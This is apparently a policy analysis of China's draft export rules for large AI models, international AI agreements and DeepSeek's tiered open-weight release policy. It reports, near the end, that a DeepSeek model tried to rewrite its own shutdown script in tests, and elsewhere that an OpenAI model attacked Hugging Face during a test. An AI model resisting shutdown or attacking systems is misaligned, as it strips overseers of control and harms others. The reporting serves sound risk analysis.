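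On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered the open release and overseas licensing of "certain" recently released and upcoming models, according to Yicai's *MiniMax Completes Technology Export Registration* (2026). Neither announcement identifies the models.

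MiniMax registered models it had already released, which is a little odd because public technology is exempt. It may have wanted to license them separately to foreign customers, or simply to be safe. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the registrations as an approval, but under the announcement they are a record of an export. Two leading companies got through the system within days, though that is not evidence of how MOFCOM would handle a model it was worried about.

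Some in the industry welcomed the procedure. The founder of an AI startup told Cailianshe, in *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Abroad* (2026), that smaller companies had previously held back overseas business because they had to guess where the legal boundaries lay.

### Protecting technology or preventing misuse?

The draft gives an automatic licence to open releases but not to models licensed to a single foreign client. That would be backwards if MOFCOM's main aim were to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. The client is a known company that can sign a contract and answer questions, while an open release reaches everyone, including people whom no exporter would knowingly supply, and nobody can undo it.

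The arrangement makes more sense as protection for commercial technology. A developer that publishes its weights has chosen to share them, while the controls apply to a company that wants to transfer technology its competitors cannot yet get. The registration duty also covers foreign takeovers, a live issue since April 2026, when, according to Caixin, China's economic planners demanded that Meta undo its purchase of the AI agent company Manus. MOFCOM had already used the catalogue for such a purpose in August 2020, when it added content-recommendation technology while Washington was pressing for the sale of TikTok.

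Commentary in state media supports this reading. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says that updating the catalogue can prevent advanced Chinese technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others. MOFCOM's spokesperson also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense for protecting a technological lead, but a model does not become harmless just because better ones exist. A partial defence is that controlling an old Chinese model achieves little if criminals can download an equally capable foreign one.

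Liu, Jiang and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun explain in *AI Companies Going Abroad* (2026) that China controls dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, under a separate export control law. MOFCOM could have used that law for large models. By putting them in the trade catalogue instead, it treated them mainly as valuable technology. The two systems overlap, though, and the principles in the 2023 catalogue allow MOFCOM to prohibit exports for reasons of national security or human safety.

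The United States once made a similar distinction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The administration exempted open models because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threats, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). American officials had justified the rule on security grounds, so lighter rules for open models do not by themselves prove a commercial motive. A government may also think that it cannot stop open releases, or that they do more good than harm.

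Yuyuan Tantian makes a version of the second argument, saying that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one and that open weights let researchers around the world find and reproduce security problems. This is a real benefit, but neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's statement requires a model to pass such tests before it can be licensed for open release.

The two cyber items are the best evidence that MOFCOM is also concerned about misuse. Its spokesperson warns that AI-driven malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and that it could endanger humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained it. The draft would prohibit its export. The easing for open source would not apply, because a prohibited technology is not eligible for any licence, automatic or otherwise, so a developer could not lawfully publish a new tool of this kind openly.

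AI-assisted vulnerability discovery is only restricted, and the spokesperson's offer of automatic licences for open-sourcing "AI technologies" makes no exception for it, so as worded the offer would cover a powerful new bug-finding tool. The developer could publish the tool worldwide after filing for an automatic licence, but would need an ordinary licence to supply it to one foreign security firm. Publishing such tools can help defenders, who use them to repair their systems. Caixin reported in July that an open model from Z.ai had helped fix vulnerabilities after an OpenAI model attacked the AI site Hugging Face during a test. But the same tool would also help attackers, and unless MOFCOM kept the power to refuse an automatic licence, it would have no obvious point at which to weigh the two uses.

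General-purpose models are harder to classify, because a model trained to write ordinary software may also be able to write code for a cyberattack. If MOFCOM counted every such model as malicious-code technology, it would have to prohibit the open release of China's best coding models, which seems incompatible with its promise of automatic licences. If it counts only purpose-built tools, a general model with the same abilities can be released under an automatic licence. None of the three tests for large models measures dangerous abilities directly, so the draft sets no level of cyberattack ability at which MOFCOM would block a general model's release.

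## Would China accept international limits on releasing models?

China has made the most progress on the least demanding commitment, an arrangement to warn other governments about serious AI incidents. It has also proposed that countries recognise each other's safety tests. It has not offered to withhold the weights of models above an agreed level of danger, or to sign a binding treaty with inspections. None of the summit statements it has signed since 2023 sets a condition for publishing weights.

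### Summits and the United Nations

Governments issued a joint statement at each of the four global AI summits between 2023 and early 2026, and China signed three of them.

| Summit | China's position | Closest point to a release rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Recognition that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Did not sign the ministers' statement | Agreement to work on thresholds for severe risks |
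| Paris, February 2025 | Signed; the US and UK did not | General call for AI to be open, safe and secure |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed, as did the US | General call for secure and trustworthy AI |

The thresholds discussed at Seoul could have become a shared rule about which weights to withhold. China did not join, but Zhipu, the Beijing company now known as Z.ai, signed separate company commitments there. These included a promise not to deploy a model if the company could not keep the model's risks below set thresholds.

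China has traditionally preferred to discuss AI at the UN, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Most UN members have no frontier developer, so capacity building suits them better than a release limit, which would bind a handful of companies, mostly in China and the United States.

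### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, WAICO, in July 2025. At a press conference in June 2026, it invited all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and others, but not the United States. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

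China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The ministry's summary of the agreement includes no power to test models, inspect developers or punish members. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and "supporting an open-source ecosystem". WAICO's work on standards might one day produce a common test for releasing models, but its role in open source is to spread open-source AI.

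Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with access to models instead of development finance. They cite Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who argues that countries receiving open models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. MOFCOM has promised WAICO members easier exports, including of technology they need for joint rule-making, according to the spokesperson's answers published by CCTV News. China could therefore shape how members use its models, but rules agreed with those members would not bind American developers.

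### Sharing incident reports

On 20 September 2026, just after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The official Chinese account called the discussions constructive but gave no details of the AI talks (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met that week, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

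Two months later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel, how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Nothing in these accounts of the September and November talks concerns open weights.

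Bessent wanted each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This is easier when a developer offers its model through an API, because it can see suspicious requests. A developer that has published its weights may learn of an attack only from the victim, or not at all. If the two governments want the channel to cover open models, they will have to decide who reports an incident when the developer is in one country and the person running the model is in another.

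China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but this is weak evidence about its attitude to release rules. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits. Signing would therefore not have obliged China to withhold any model. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either.

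### Testing before release

China's 2025 action plan proposed that countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Governments could do this while running different tests, and it would not require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model.

China has no single official tester comparable to UK AISI. Its nominal counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, and its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. When Singer and colleagues studied it that June, its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and it did not test models itself. Its exact relationship to the government was unclear, but the researchers suspected the government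 backed it mainly to gain a place in those discussions.

Some CnAISDA members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do run tests. Some of their work resembles foreign testing for catastrophic risks, such as checking whether a model can advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues sometimes found its quality hard to judge. Work on a joint testing method could start with these institutions, but the two sides would still need to agree on the tasks, the pass mark and how much help testers may give the model.

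A short testing period before a model's weights are released is practical. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 eleven days before it uploaded the weights, and British and American government testers published preliminary results during that time. A release norm would have required Moonshot to wait for such results and act on them.

### Withholding weights above a danger level

The official statement closest to a non-proliferation policy came from MOFCOM on 16 October. Its spokesperson said China wanted to work with other countries "on the basis of mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit" to address the risks of AI technology proliferation and loss of control (translated from the text published by CCTV News). The same spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technologies, so the ministry probably did not count ordinary open releases as proliferation.

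Chinese scholars have been more specific. Huang Li's negative list for open models, part of the domestic debate, would bar developers from publishing weights that someone could use to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. It would also cover models whose published parameters could help find system vulnerabilities. These criteria are based on danger, unlike the size, computing and ranking thresholds in MOFCOM's draft. The second is very broad, because many good coding models can find vulnerabilities. An international agreement would need to specify how difficult to find or how numerous the vulnerabilities had to be.

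Other countries' participation matters because attackers can switch to another country's model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a simple model in which each actor without access to a withheld AI model finds a substitute at a yearly rate λ, the combined rate for routes such as theft, independent development and foreign releases. The average wait is 1/λ years. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders wait 1.43 years (λ = 0.70).

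Suppose, for illustration, that foreign releases account for 0.5 of each rate. If every country withheld comparable models, the attackers' average wait would rise to 1/0.45, or 2.2 years, and the defenders' to 1/0.20, or 5 years. A joint limit would delay attackers longer than one country could alone, but it would delay defenders even more. Beijing presents its open models as help for poorer countries, so it could reasonably argue against a limit that made no provision for defenders.

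### A binding treaty with verification

None of China's official AI proposals or statements described above includes international inspection of developers. The WAICO agreement is binding in the sense that governments signed it, but joining an organisation that supports open source is very different from accepting a ban on certain releases.

Some breaches of a release treaty would be easy to detect, because any government with enough computing power can download and test weights uploaded to a public site. But by then the release is irreversible. To prevent a breach, inspectors would need access to unreleased models or would have to trust each country's tests of its own developers' models. China and the United States would both have reason to fear that inspectors might learn about military uses or steal valuable technology. The treaty would also need to require developers to protect their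 weights from theft, because stolen weights can spread without any official release.

### Why Beijing might refuse, and why it might agree

China's shortage of computing power is one reason to refuse. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five per cent of US computing power, which put it two years behind. The four biggest American technology firms spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals spent less than $40 billion. Under a release limit, Chinese developers would lose some of the outside help that partly makes up for this shortage.

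A limit would also affect Chinese companies more than the leading American ones. The American companies already keep their best models closed, so a ban on publishing frontier weights would change little for them, but Chinese companies would lose a way into foreign markets. In an interview that Cheung and Wang cite, Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said Americans "just don't accept your API" if you are a Chinese company. Chinese legal scholars have also noticed that US law has no good tool for blocking published weights, and an international limit could give Washington one.

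According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, Beijing already sees US restrictions on chips and model weights as attempts to maintain technological hegemony. Chinese officials could easily see a limit on open models the same way, especially if American companies had helped set the threshold.

Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may change its mind and "find them to be too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". This partly answers the complaint about unfairness, because Chinese hospitals and power companies would benefit from keeping such models away from criminals even if American companies gave up nothing.

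A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a reason to doubt that China would accept limits. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. This argument is more convincing about rival states than about criminals. An attempt to take over UK AISI's simulated company network with Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 cost less than $50, so a single attack does not require a country's computing power.

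People who expect China to agree can also cite the draft export catalogue, which shows that Chinese officials are willing to write AI capability thresholds into rules. An international agreement could use those thresholds to identify the models it covers, but MOFCOM would need to add a test of whether a model is dangerous and a power to refuse.

A high threshold would be easier for Beijing to accept, because most Chinese models could stay open. Cheung and Wang's account of the benefits of openness supports the case for refusal, but they also expect China to adopt tiered rules domestically. The remaining difficulty is what China would get in return. If its main objection is a shortage of computing power, more access to chips would be the obvious compensation, but according to Stanciuc, the September talks left out chip export controls.

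### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek has written itself limits that resemble a release norm. On 3 December 2026 it published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the transparency section of its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses open weights and hosted services separately, so a model it approves for its website or API does not automatically qualify for open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026).

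For each of the four risks, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models worldwide. Zhao (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Sets a "Threshold" for Open Source* that overall rankings do not decide the tier. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at cyberattacks would therefore face the stricter rules.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
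|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to DeepSeek's red lines, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

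Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the safety filters used in its hosted service, because those filters do not come with the weights. Liu Xiaojie (2026) stresses this difference between the published weights and the hosted service in *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy*. In an assessment Concordia AI published about a week before the policy appeared, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them.

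In *DeepSeek Rewrites the Rules! Not Every Model Can Be Open-Sourced*, Cheng (2026) writes that for L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. It also promises to keep its model evaluation teams independent of the teams that manage releases.

Because the tiers compare a new model with its rivals, a rival's release can lower the tier a model falls into. If DeepSeek had applied them to Kimi K3 using the British and American ExploitBench scores, the model would have landed in L2 for cyberattacks, with 32 per cent against 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, a new model scoring 30 per cent would have fallen into L1, though its ability to cause harm would be the same as if Kimi K3 had not been released. DeepSeek can argue that a second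 model adds little if criminals already have a better one, but if several companies followed this rule, each release could raise the level permitted for the next. The red lines set a fixed limit only if DeepSeek defines them by how dangerous a model is and does not move them.

Outsiders will have trouble checking DeepSeek's release decisions. The company relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, and it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, as ChinaTechNews notes. With each model, it promises to publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for release. An international agreement would probably need more than this, including a common definition of the red lines.

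DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework's first version, from July 2025, has three zones. Developers may deploy green-zone models with routine monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. A strict reading of "controlled deployment" would keep yellow-zone models behind an API. DeepSeek's policy leaves more room for open release at L2 and L3.

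### Company promises and state policy

None of the reports on DeepSeek's policy mentions a government order. Liu doubts that companies will reliably keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. Companies and the state have also diverged before, as when Zhipu signed the Seoul company commitments but the government did not sign the ministers' statement.

Still, the policy is some evidence of what Chinese companies think the authorities will tolerate. Digitimes reported in September 2025 that Chinese companies kept information about AI risks confidential, partly because of Beijing's caution. DeepSeek now considers it acceptable to discuss cyberattacks and loss of control publicly, and to say that it might withhold a model. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, the minimum in China's 2023 trial rules on ethics review for science and technology. That suggests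 DeepSeek built its process around an existing state requirement, though the rules do not require its three tiers.

The tiers would be much stronger evidence of state policy if TC260 copied them into a standard, or if MOFCOM made passing them a condition of an automatic licence. Chinese negotiators would then have a domestic rule to offer other countries, and DeepSeek's competitors would have to follow it too.
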